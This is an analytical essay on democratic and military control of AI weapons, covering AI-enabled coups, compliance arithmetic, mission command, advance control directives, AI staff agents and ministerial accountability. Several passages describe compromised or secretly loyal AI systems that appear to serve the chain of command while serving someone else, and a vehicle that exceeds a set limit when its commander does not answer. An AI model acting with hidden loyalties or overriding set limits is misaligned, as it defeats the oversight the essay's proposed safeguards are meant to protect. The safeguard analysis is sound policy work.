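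One of their scenarios combines all three. During a confrontation with a rival power, officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. This scenario is more believable than one about a conspiracy because nobody in it sets out to build an army for a coup.

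The authors also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer. Employees can now use their company's best models because they need them for research. If AI takes over the research, senior executives or officials might be the only people left with access. A leader in that position could get advice from AI on how to outmanoeuvre courts and legislators, who would have nothing comparable to help them respond. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on companies' internal use of AI, similarly contrasts the many conspirators in a traditional coup with the small group that might carry one out using AI.

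A compromised system poses the same danger but is harder to notice. It would appear to serve the armed forces while serving someone outside the chain of command. The risk is greatest when one company supplies most of a military's AI and understands it far better than the inspectors do. In 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to compromise a system unnoticed, but left open whether concealment or detection would improve faster.

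Finally, other people can still constrain a ruler after a coup. In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Davidson described a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. The officers had taken the state by force but still needed other people to make the country work. Davidson thinks a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people, and strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their effect. The ruler could eventually replace the original supporters too.

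### Proposed safeguards for military AI

Forethought recommends that developers train autonomous weapons to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, and that many independent groups test them in a wide range of scenarios before deployment. It more tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing at a country's own citizens, which would leave only human troops to deal with any domestic insurrection.

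They would also limit how many autonomous weapons one person can control. One way is to keep the existing chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general could use a large force only through them. Another is to require several people to approve orders to a large group. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Junior officers seem more practical for a fast battle, because each could act at once within a small area. Joint approval suits slower decisions, such as moving a thousand armed drones to the capital. Neither would help much if the president's staff held the administrator accounts and could reassign the drones to themselves.

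One proposal for guarding against compromised systems is to have several suppliers of autonomous weapons. Those suppliers might all build on the same company's models, so the proposal also includes having several AI developers. It adds a remote off-switch under human control, which should work through simple fixed code and not depend on the AI behaving as intended.

The White House memorandum bars suppliers from keeping an off-switch, so the government would have to hold it. If the President alone held it, the switch could stop a rogue general but not a rogue president. It might be better to give a second switch to someone the President can't dismiss, though that would give an enemy another target.

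How much say suppliers should have is also disputed. Forethought wants contracts that give AI companies and governments enough bargaining power to veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. The Pentagon refused to accept even two fixed limits from Anthropic. Someone can believe that officers and lawyers make control accountable without wanting a company to have the same role, since officers swear an oath and answer to military courts, while a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders.

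The paper concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that removing them would be difficult and visible, and that some leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance.

### How numbers affect compliance

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. An unlawful order needs 20 people, and each of them complies with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is

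0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. If software takes over most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance is

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

or about 73%. Each person is as willing to comply as before, but the order is six times as likely to go through.

A thousand drones that run the same software with the same settings will normally respond to an order in the same way, so their responses aren't independent. If the software has a 0.9 chance of accepting the order, so does the whole force, and adding another thousand drones gives no extra protection. The result depends almost entirely on the people who trained the software and chose its settings. A system that reliably rejected the order would stop every drone at once. Copies that received different information could still act differently, but they wouldn't differ in conscience or courage as 20 officers do.

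The leader may also be able to find out in advance whether the software would obey an order. Asking a general whether he would help close the legislature is dangerous, because he might report the conversation. A leader who controls the software could instead test the order on a copy that reports to nobody.

Real people don't decide independently, though. In the AXRP interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to work out what the others will do. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. They sometimes gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander has reason to think the others agreed.

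Suppose that on half of all occasions people expect the order to succeed, and each complies with probability 0.99. On the other half they expect it to fail, and each complies with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all 20 comply is now

½ × (0.99²⁰ + 0.81²⁰) ≈ 0.42

The same calculation for three people gives about 75%.

| Who must carry out the order | Chance that all comply if decisions are independent | Chance that all comply if expectations are shared |
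|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 12% | 42% |
| 3 people | 73% | 75% |
| Identical copies of one system | 90% | 90% |

All of these probabilities are invented. In both columns, twenty people protect better than three, but the advantage is much smaller when they watch one another. A leader can weaken the protection further by replacing anyone who refuses. If each of the 20 posts has one substitute who is as likely to comply as the first person, and decisions are independent, the chance of filling every post with someone who complies rises from 12% to about 82%. A coup also doesn't need everyone's help. Davidson thinks that a secretly loyal tenth of an automated force might be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The calculation is therefore good evidence that removing people makes an unlawful order easier to carry out, but it doesn't reliably show how much easier.

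### Loyalty to a constitution

Many defenders of intermediaries would make the same case without mentioning coups. The United States Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to raise armies, make their rules and fund them for no more than two years at a time. In both the United States and Britain, soldiers owe loyalty to an institution that outlasts the person giving orders. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath doesn't mention the President, although enlisted soldiers also promise to obey the President's orders. British Army recruits swear allegiance to the monarch, who reigns but does not govern, rather than to the prime minister.

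Legal advice divides authority within the chain of command, because a commander who rejects it may have to explain why if an investigator later finds the lawyer's note. If a machine ran the legal check and gave the result only to the commander issuing the order, the commander would still get the advice, but no one else could testify to it.

Loyalty to an institution is difficult to write into software, and Forethought examines three ways to handle cases where the law is unclear. A system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that would give them enormous power, because their intentions might not be apparent to anyone else. It could follow a court or committee, but then the committee could use it to stage a coup. It could interpret the text for itself, but someone might find an unforeseen loophole.

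Armies face the same problem with the courts and manage it because soldiers use their judgement. The authors think the military would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. Loyalty to a constitution includes judging who is entitled to speak for it, and nobody can write a rule that covers every case in advance. This seems a better argument for keeping people in the chain than the arithmetic, because it holds even if each of them is quite likely to comply.

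American law may not settle the matter. Davidson told AXRP that the Constitution is clearly intended to limit the President's control of the military, but that its framers did not plan for robots. He was not confident that its literal text forbids an army of machines that obeys only the President. Officials could point out that drones have never checked whether an order is legal, and continue that practice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligent AI, argues that such a system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

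Scholars also disagree about how far a human officer's duty to obey civilian authority extends. Graham Parsons (2025) argues that a politically neutral officer must sometimes disobey in extraordinary circumstances. Kori Schake and Jason Smith criticised this view, and Parsons published a reply. Engineers will struggle to build this duty into a machine while experts disagree about what it requires.

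### Intermediaries who block lawful orders

People who can stop an illegal order can also stop a legal one, as the officials who hid troop numbers from President Trump showed. The arithmetic makes this objection look worse. If each of 20 people wrongly blocks a lawful order 2% of the time, whether from caution, misunderstanding or dislike of the policy, about a third of all lawful orders fail:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

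When three people can each veto an order, only about 6% of orders fail. Unlawful orders to close a legislature are very rare in established democracies, while lawful orders are routine, so a country that gives 20 people a veto will constantly have lawful orders blocked.

Risa Brooks offers a standard that answers part of this objection. Officers owe civilian leaders candid advice, even when it is unwelcome, but must not insist that their own view prevails or distort the advice to get the result they prefer. Under this standard, a lawyer can warn the president that an order is illegal but must not exaggerate the legal risk to stop a policy.

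People can make a leader accountable without being able to stop him. Suppose that each of 20 people who know about an unlawful order has an independent 5% chance of reporting it to Congress. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%, compared with 14% if only three people know. They can do this without a veto, which would let them hold up lawful orders. But people who know about lawful secret operations can leak those too.

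Witnesses are useless if an order removes the people they would report to, as an order to close the legislature does. Someone has to be able to refuse such an order before it takes effect. It would make sense to require several people to agree before anyone uses a large force against domestic institutions, while letting one commander approve an urgent strike on a missile launcher abroad. This rule would give defenders of intermediaries only part of what they want, but supporters of direct command would find it much easier to accept.

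### Whether fewer soldiers would mean fewer coups

Coups have usually needed officers. According to Forethought, military or other elites used or threatened force in more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If machines replaced many officers, fewer people could plot a coup, and a civilian government might be safer.

Some evidence for this comes from an earlier change in technology. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) measured how many tanks and armoured vehicles armies around the world had relative to their manpower from 1979 to 2019, and found that coups were less likely where armies were more mechanised. New equipment may keep officers content, but the paper favours the explanation that fighting between army units becomes much more destructive when both sides have armour, so potential plotters are more afraid that a coup will go wrong.

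That explanation may not apply to drones. Tank crews can be afraid of killing fellow soldiers or dying themselves, whereas a plotter with uncrewed machines would mostly be risking equipment. Choulis and colleagues also cite earlier research that associates larger armies with fewer coup attempts, possibly because plotters in them find it harder to recruit and coordinate. Replacing soldiers with machines would give an army more equipment per soldier, which is associated with fewer coups, but would also make the army smaller, which is associated with more coups. These studies don't show which effect would be larger, and neither finding is based on armies that fight without crews.

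The objection also covers only coups by the military. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state dismantles the courts, legislatures and other bodies that limit their power. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups but less so against executive ones, and cited Venezuela and the weakening of checks in Hungary. He thinks an American president would find it very hard to get active military help with an executive coup, because personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. In an established democracy, replacing these personnel would therefore reduce the already small risk of a military coup but increase the larger risk of an executive one. Replacing them might make more sense in a country where officers regularly overthrow elected governments, at least while the elected leader could be trusted.

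Even the risk from officers would fall only if control of the machines stayed spread among many people. If five generals controlled most of an automated army, a plotter would need to persuade far fewer people than in an army of 200,000 soldiers.

### Premises that remain speculative

Machines that can fully replace soldiers are the most distant prospect in the argument. Palladium's *War by Other Means*, a magazine essay, reports that both sides in Ukraine have used fully autonomous drones, which have killed people, but that full autonomy has only just begun to affect strategy. It predicts that people will remain in maintenance, refinement and training even as machines take over more of the fighting. A leader who wanted to hold a capital city for months would still need many people to do that work, guard buildings and run the government.

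Exclusive access has become less speculative since 2025. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release, and *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the model reduces the number of people needed for some routes to a coup. The post is mainly about targeted disruption, which could help a plotter at the start but not with governing the country afterwards.

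It is also uncertain whether armed forces would accept weapons that put a leader's orders above the law. Forethought's scenarios describe how this could happen but include no estimate of how likely it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, about concentrated power in general, that an argument for catastrophe has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that a leader could replace the people who do the correcting, which depends on machines that don't yet exist.

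A more modest version of the case is that intermediaries can serve as witnesses. If software compiles the target list and drafts the plan, fewer people may know what a leader asked for and be able to give evidence about it later, even if no soldier loses their job.

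## The view that commanders should decide within political limits

Some people think a military commander is the right person to be in charge of the AI. On this view, politicians decide what a war is for and what the armed forces may not do in it. A trained officer then directs the AI systems within those limits and takes responsibility for the results.

A president is well placed to judge whether destroying an enemy missile depot is worth the risk of a wider war, but probably doesn't know that the software on the attacking drones mistakes fuel trucks for launchers in heavy rain. The commander has trained with the drones and knows the terrain. A court could also convict him personally for an unlawful attack, which gives him a strong reason to find out how the software fails before he uses it. American presidents face much less risk of prosecution because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that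 they have broad immunity for official acts. If the launchers scatter, the commander can change the plan in minutes without asking twenty people to agree.

### Huntington's objective control

Samuel Huntington set out the theory behind this arrangement in *The Soldier and the State*. He wanted an army that was strong enough to defend the country but would not try to run it. Civilians can secure obedience by putting the army under a particular party, class or branch of government and filling the officer corps with people who share its values. Huntington called this "subjective control" and thought it drew officers into politics and made them worse at their jobs. He preferred "objective control", in which civilians leave officers to run operations, and officers in return stay out of politics and serve whichever government legitimately holds power. Huntington relied more on professional pride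 to keep officers obedient than Feaver, who relies on monitoring and punishment.

Under objective control, a minister would set the aim and the rules of engagement, and officers would choose, configure and task the AI.

Critics reply that policy and operations cannot be cleanly separated. Suppose a minister tells a commander to destroy the launchers and keep civilian deaths low. Someone must decide how confident the software has to be before a drone attacks. If the threshold is very high, the drones will leave alone some launchers that may later fire on a city, and if it is lower, they will kill more truck drivers by mistake. Setting this seemingly technical threshold is a political choice because it trades some people's lives against others'. Eliot Cohen rejected the idea of separate political and military spheres in *Supreme Command* for much the same reason.

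A defender of objective control could propose that the minister set the threshold and the commander decide everything else. But a minister who can claim one setting can claim others, leaving officers in control of only what politicians haven't yet taken an interest in. Officers could also end up with too much power. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, recalls Huntington's warning that democracies may have more to fear from a military expert with superior technical knowledge than from an open coup. If only officers understand what the threshold does, the minister's approval of it provides little civilian control.

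### Mission command

Armed forces have a similar arrangement within their own ranks, called mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates an aim and limits and lets them choose the method. The idea dates from the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when battles became too large and too fast for one general to direct. NATO's definition calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that many people wrongly take this to mean that headquarters plans and subordinates merely carry out the plan. Even the Russian army, with its rigid orders from above, decentralises execution in that sense. The article argues that headquarters should centralise only the intent.

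AI makes it easier for headquarters to centralise all other decisions. A general who can watch one platoon on a screen, with software predicting what it will run into next, will be tempted to tell the platoon where to go. An American officer raised this worry in 1996, predicting that mission command would die with the last company commander who had no digital equipment. The French army has complained that digital tools that centralise command can slow down or discourage subordinates.

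AI also helps junior leaders act alone. Software that runs on a drone or a tablet can identify threats and suggest responses without contacting headquarters, which is useful when the enemy is jamming the radio. Headquarters will probably take more control in peacetime and in small wars, where communications are reliable, and lose it in a war against an enemy who can cut them. If an army has spent ten years directing platoons from headquarters, its lieutenants may then be out of practice at making their own decisions.

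Generals who want ministers to leave operations alone have another reason not to direct platoons from headquarters. A minister can look at the same screen, and a general who uses it to direct platoons will struggle to explain why the minister shouldn't do the same.

Mission command also depends on knowing what subordinates can do, which is harder with software. A captain who can plan a river crossing can presumably read a map. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites tests by the research organisation METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who inferred from the first result that the model could do simpler tasks, as he might with a captain, would trust it with the wrong jobs.

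Nichols still wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, provided that they test the agents on real mission tasks and take responsibility for every risk themselves. His experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project in which dozens of them search for underpriced computer hardware. The project is fair evidence that agents can work from a statement of intent, but it didn't expose them to an adversary trying to deceive or destroy them.

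### Meaningful human command

Debates about autonomous weapons usually centre on "meaningful human control", which roughly means that a person supervises the weapon, understands what it is doing and can step in. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that people can't always do this. A system that defends a network against cyber attack may act faster than anyone can follow. An underwater vehicle may spend weeks crossing an ocean while almost nothing happens, and whoever is watching will stop paying attention. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand, when they have time and expert advice, and remain responsible for what follows.

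The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter position. It wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time, and states to ban those that target human beings. Devitt proposes that a commander who thinks a particular weapon is justified should have to set out the justification in a document called an advance control directive, but doesn't claim that any particular weapon is justified.

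This document is based on the advance care directives that patients sign to tell doctors which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Devitt concedes that there is considerable evidence that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few people can foresee the choices their doctors will face. War is at least as unpredictable, and the enemy tries to create situations that the planners didn't consider. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to the few functions that people can plan for.

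### An advance control directive, step by step

Long before the operation, the commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators to run the system through many simulated missions. They slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones so that people can follow each decision. The commander then writes and signs the directive. Devitt lists nine things it should cover, including the machine's weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, how much risk the commander will accept, and which failures are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's. More senior commanders need to understand a summary and accept ultimate responsibility.

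Suppose the commander is sending drones to hunt the launchers in the valley and expects the enemy to jam all communication with them. With invented details, the directive might look like this:

| Subject | What the commander fixes beforehand | What the drones may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One type of missile launcher and nothing else | Attack each vehicle that the software identifies as that launcher |
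| Place | The valley floor, except the village and 300 metres around it | Choose their own routes and attack inside the area |
| Time | 02:00 to 04:00 | Stop at 04:00, even if launchers remain |
| Traffic | At most 20 other heavy vehicles in the valley | Count vehicles, and stop attacking if there are more |
| Records | Every image, identification and attack | Store the log and deliver it when contact resumes |

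The traffic limit comes from the simulations. Say that the software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes 5% of other heavy vehicles for launchers. If the valley holds 8 launchers and 20 trucks, the drones will on average attack

0.95 × 8 = 7.6 launchers and 0.05 × 20 = 1 truck

so about 12% of their attacks will hit the wrong vehicle. If 200 trucks are passing through, they will attack 7.6 launchers and 10 trucks, and about 57% of the attacks will be mistakes. The software is equally accurate in both cases. A commander who knew only that it was "95% accurate" would have no idea which of these operations he was approving.

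Devitt says little about when the authority lapses, except that a directive covers "a specified temporal period". A time limit is easy to enforce because a drone only needs a clock. The traffic limit, which isn't part of Devitt's scheme, is less reliable because the drones count trucks with the same sensors that mistake them for launchers. Devitt warns that software can report 95% confidence in a truck that is really a cardboard cut-out, or misread every vehicle in fog. Losing contact can't end the authority, since the directive exists for periods without contact. The commander therefore has to rely on limits the drones can apply themselves, and can't count on recalling them if he learns something new at 02:30.

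In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's term but give the machine more freedom. They start from mission command, so the commander states an intent and the machine works out how to achieve it. A machine might divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines. They accept that a machine can't return a commander's trust, but think a commander can have enough confidence in its behaviour to delegate within limits.

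Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example of an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route with some cover and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it only once the vehicle is under way. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success for mission command because the vehicle served the commander's purpose of saving the soldier.

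The vehicle relaxed a limit when nobody answered, as a good sergeant probably would have. Armed drones with the same design might carry on past 04:00 because two launchers were still moving. Devitt's scheme rules this out because the machine can't depart from the authorised actions. Devitt also expects orders to machines to be longer and more detailed than orders to people, which is almost the opposite of mission command. For weapons, Devitt's version seems much safer, and it makes the political limits effective. It will also miss opportunities that a human subordinate would have taken. Neither proposal has been tested in operations, and Australia, Devitt's case study, has not adopted advance control directives.

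### Replacing staff officers with AI agents

A commander's headquarters staff collects intelligence, checks supplies, drafts plans and writes orders, and some researchers want AI agents to do much of this work. Benjamin Jensen, a strategy scholar and Army reserve officer, makes the case in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. Staffs have grown with every new kind of warfare, which makes them slow to coordinate. They also need large command posts, whose radio emissions are easy to detect, and Russia has lost many such posts in Ukraine. Jensen thinks that a smaller team with AI agents could compare more plans and spend less time making slides and more time asking what might go wrong. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly predicts that agents will represent planners, logisticians and intelligence officers within a few years.

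Jensen's article is based on Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which compares three designs for such a staff. The team tested each design on three ways China might attack Taiwan: a blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. In each case, and across several AI models, the best design had people and agents continuously revise a plan and offer the commander several options. These were planning exercises, so they can show which design produces better plans on paper but not which plans would work against an enemy. The Pentagon's AI office supported the research, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which supplies the military with AI, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the tests.

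Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report a worse experience with Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players realised this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

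In another exercise that month, Army strategists drafted a response to a Chinese cyber attack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and it wasn't in Donovan's output either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent, but one exercise is too little evidence for that, especially as the human strategists also missed Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The war game is more persuasive because it showed a weakness in the players that a better model might not fix. People may check a plan even less if the system that wrote it is usually right.

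A smaller staff would cause less delay, but it would also voice less dissent. A logistics officer who has driven the road can tell the commander that the fuel won't arrive. An intelligence officer can warn that a report on a depot comes from one unreliable source, and can repeat the warning when the commander no longer wants to hear it. A commander can order an AI agent to criticise the plan, and the agent may do this well, perhaps better than a nervous captain. But the commander decides when to ask and who sees the answer, and the agent won't resign or approach an inspector general on its own initiative. Future commanders also learn to recognise bad plans by doing staff work, so an army that hands it all to agents may eventually have nobody qualified to supervise them.

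Jensen's proposal keeps people in the headquarters, and he worries that lazy users will rely on models instead of thinking for themselves. An army could adopt the agents and still protect a few posts whose holders must give the commander a written opinion before they see the software's output. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to think about a problem before they consult AI.

### Civilians with their own analysts

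AI could also change the argument between commanders and the politicians who set their limits. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed his estimate as "wildly off the mark". In an essay he describes as speculative, Echevarria thinks the estimate would have been harder to dismiss if Shinseki had been able to support it with an analysis of hundreds of past campaigns. Civilians would still make the final decision, but they might not dare to overrule a general who had better data.

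Civilians could answer with analytic AI of their own, as Risa Brooks suggests, and use it to find the weak assumptions in a general's plan. This would help a defence secretary set sensible limits without taking over the operation, and it would improve the general's advice, since he would expect to be questioned. Echevarria predicts something more like an arms race in analysis, in which the company with the best record of predictions joins civilians and generals in the discussion.

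It would be worse if both sides used that company's model. If two independent analyses each miss a fatal flaw in a plan one time in ten, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. If the secretary and the general put the same question to the same model, both may miss it nearly one time in ten, and their agreement will make everyone more confident. In CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education*, every level of the army, from squads to the largest headquarters, would draw on one shared AI model. This would spread both lessons and mistakes quickly, and a civilian adviser who used the same model would be a poor check on it. The secretary needs a different model, different data or, most simply, some people who have formed their own view.

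Deferring to the model may also be safer for a commander's career. Echevarria expects that after a failed operation, commanders will face questions in courts-martial and congressional hearings about what the official analysis recommended. A commander who lost after overruling the model would have to explain why, without the excuse that he had followed its recommendation.

### Command responsibility

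The case for leaving decisions to commanders relies heavily on their legal responsibility. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a modern version of the rule. Military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Britain, France and Australia have joined the court, but the United States has not.

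The rule assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, because it has no intentions that a court could judge. If the drones in the valley attacked a convoy of refugees, prosecutors would have to treat them as weapons and ask what the commander himself did wrong.

Whether he is to blame then depends largely on what he could foresee. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on blame in teams of people and AI, distinguishes recklessness, which is foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it, from negligence, which is never considering a probable harm. The commander was reckless if he launched the drones despite an intelligence officer's warning about the convoy, and negligent if he never asked what traffic to expect. But he may have asked, run the simulations and set the limit of 20 vehicles, and the drones may still have miscounted because dust hid most of the convoy.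 If no test had revealed that fault, it is hard to say what he should have done differently.

The court would also struggle to convict a negligent commander who carelessly allowed his drones to attack the refugees, because the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. If his soldiers had deliberately shot the refugees, the same carelessness could make him guilty, because he should have known what they were about to do. He may therefore have less to fear from the court when he uses machines than when he uses troops. American and British military law also punish negligence in performing a duty, though usually far less severely than a war crime.

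Distance can also make it harder to hold a commander responsible. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a remote commander could do about troops in a foreign country. A commander who has lost contact with his drones could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker if he chose to send them out of communication range.

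Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, call unanticipated behaviour that exceeds a commander's intent "insubordination by algorithm". The phrase conveys the danger well, but a commander can't court-martial a program as he could a soldier, only switch it off or replace it. Annett and Giordano also point out that a log of the data behind a decision doesn't explain why the decision was morally justified. The log would still help an investigator establish what the commander knew, and a signed directive would show what he had considered before launch.

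Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomous weapons leave a gap in accountability, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. Someone always decides to send the drones, but that person may not deserve the blame. Devitt argues that people misinformed by others are not to blame unless they kept themselves ignorant, and fears that the public will punish operators and commanders for faults in systems they had little power to question. If the testers knew that the sensors fail in dust and didn't tell the commander, the testers are responsible. If officials approved the drones without enough testing, responsibility falls on those officials and the minister in charge of them.

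## The view that ministers and legislatures must set the rules and answer for the results

When testers hide a fault or officials approve a weapon in a hurry, prosecuting the commander who used it does little good. Some people therefore want to hold political leaders responsible. They argue that military AI is under democratic control only if someone who answers to a legislature approved the system and the limits on its use, and can explain afterwards what the system did.

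Supporters of this view, like supporters of direct command, want elected people in charge, but they don't want those people choosing targets. A president who chooses targets answers mainly at the next election, when voters will also be thinking about prices and hospitals, while a minister may have to answer for a single strike within days. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered British aircraft to join strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without first asking the House of Commons, and two days later she was explaining the decision to MPs. On this view, May needed to know what she was authorising but didn't need to pick the aim points.

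With AI, knowing this includes knowing how often the system goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests suggest one attack in 50 will hit the wrong vehicle, and a minister approves the system for a campaign of 300 attacks. The minister should expect about

300 × 1/50 = 6

mistaken attacks. When MPs ask about one of them, the minister can't honestly call it unforeseeable. They can ask why six was acceptable, and what the minister did when the number reached ten.

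### Ministerial responsibility after Crichel Down

British ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do. They are personally responsible for their own decisions and may have to resign over them. When officials do something a minister didn't know about, the minister still has to tell Parliament what happened and put it right.

Writers usually trace the distinction to a dispute over land at Crichel Down in Dorset. The Air Ministry compulsorily bought 725 acres there in 1938 for bombing practice. The land later passed to the Ministry of Agriculture, whose officials arranged to let it to a tenant of their choice and dismissed the former owner's family, who wanted it back. A public inquiry in 1954 severely criticised the officials, and the minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned.

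In the debate that followed, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister must protect an official who carried out his explicit order and defend one who acted properly under his policy. If an official makes a minor mistake, the minister accepts responsibility and corrects it. If an official does something reprehensible without the minister's knowledge, the minister need not defend it but must still "render an account of his stewardship" to Parliament.

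People long remembered Dugdale as the honourable minister who took the blame for his officials. Government files opened in the 1980s suggested that he had approved the main decisions himself, and that anger among his own party's MPs was a major reason he resigned. Ministers rarely resign over other people's errors, and his case is therefore poor evidence that they do.

Maxwell Fyfe's rules cover some AI failures well. A minister should defend an operator who attacked within the approved limits, but need not defend an official who hid bad test results. The rules fit less well when the software kills the wrong people and nobody misbehaved. Such a case looks most like an official's mistake, but a death plainly falls outside that category, which Maxwell Fyfe limited to mistakes that raised no important question of policy and did not seriously involve anyone's rights.

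Ministers can also exploit the distinction between policy and operations. After three prisoners escaped from Parkhurst prison in 1995, the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, dismissed the head of the Prison Service, Derek Lewis, arguing that he answered for policy and Lewis for operations. Lewis replied that Howard had constantly involved himself in operations. A defence minister who adjusts targeting software could make Howard's argument after a strike goes wrong, and it would be hard to refute without a record of who changed what.

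### Written directions for AI orders

British government already has a way of making such a record, though only for spending. Each department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. If the officer considers a minister's spending plan improper, poor value or unworkable, the officer must object and ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the officer carries it out and is no longer to blame for the decision. A copy of the direction goes to the head of the National Audit Office, who passes it to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, and the department normally publishes it.

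In 1991 Sir Tim Lankester, the senior official responsible for overseas aid, objected to paying £234 million towards the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he thought a bad use of aid. British ministers had earlier linked the aid to Malaysian purchases of British arms. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed Lankester to pay. The National Audit Office investigated the project, the Public Accounts Committee held hearings, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. The public could see that Hurd had made the decision over an official's objection, but the ruling came three years after his direction, and he stayed in office.

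Something similar could work for AI. Suppose a defence minister wants drones to attack any vehicle that the software rates as at least 80% likely to be a missile launcher, instead of 90%. The officer in charge of the system could state in writing that, based on trials, the change is expected to triple the number of mistaken attacks. If the minister still wanted the change, he would have to order it in writing, and a copy would go to a parliamentary committee cleared to see secret material. The officer would have no veto, so the minister would keep the "right to be wrong" that Peter Feaver defends.

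An exchange of letters would suit settings that stay in force for weeks better than orders for a single strike, because there is no time for one while a launcher is preparing to fire. For urgent orders, a minister could give the order orally and sign it within a day or two. American law works in roughly this way for covert action (secret operations in which the government hides its role). The President must approve each operation in a written "finding", but in an emergency has 48 hours to put the decision in writing.

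The British procedure also depends on an official objecting. If a minister can change the setting from his own terminal, officials might not learn of the change in time to ask for a written direction. Officers would still have to refuse an unlawful order, because a written direction wouldn't make it lawful.

### British approval levels

Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Project staff must assess the ethical risk of every project that uses AI, which covers harm to people, bias and unreliability. They rate the risk by its likelihood and severity, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

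| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or ministers "by exception" |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of Defence, such as the joint requirements or investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Navy or Army |

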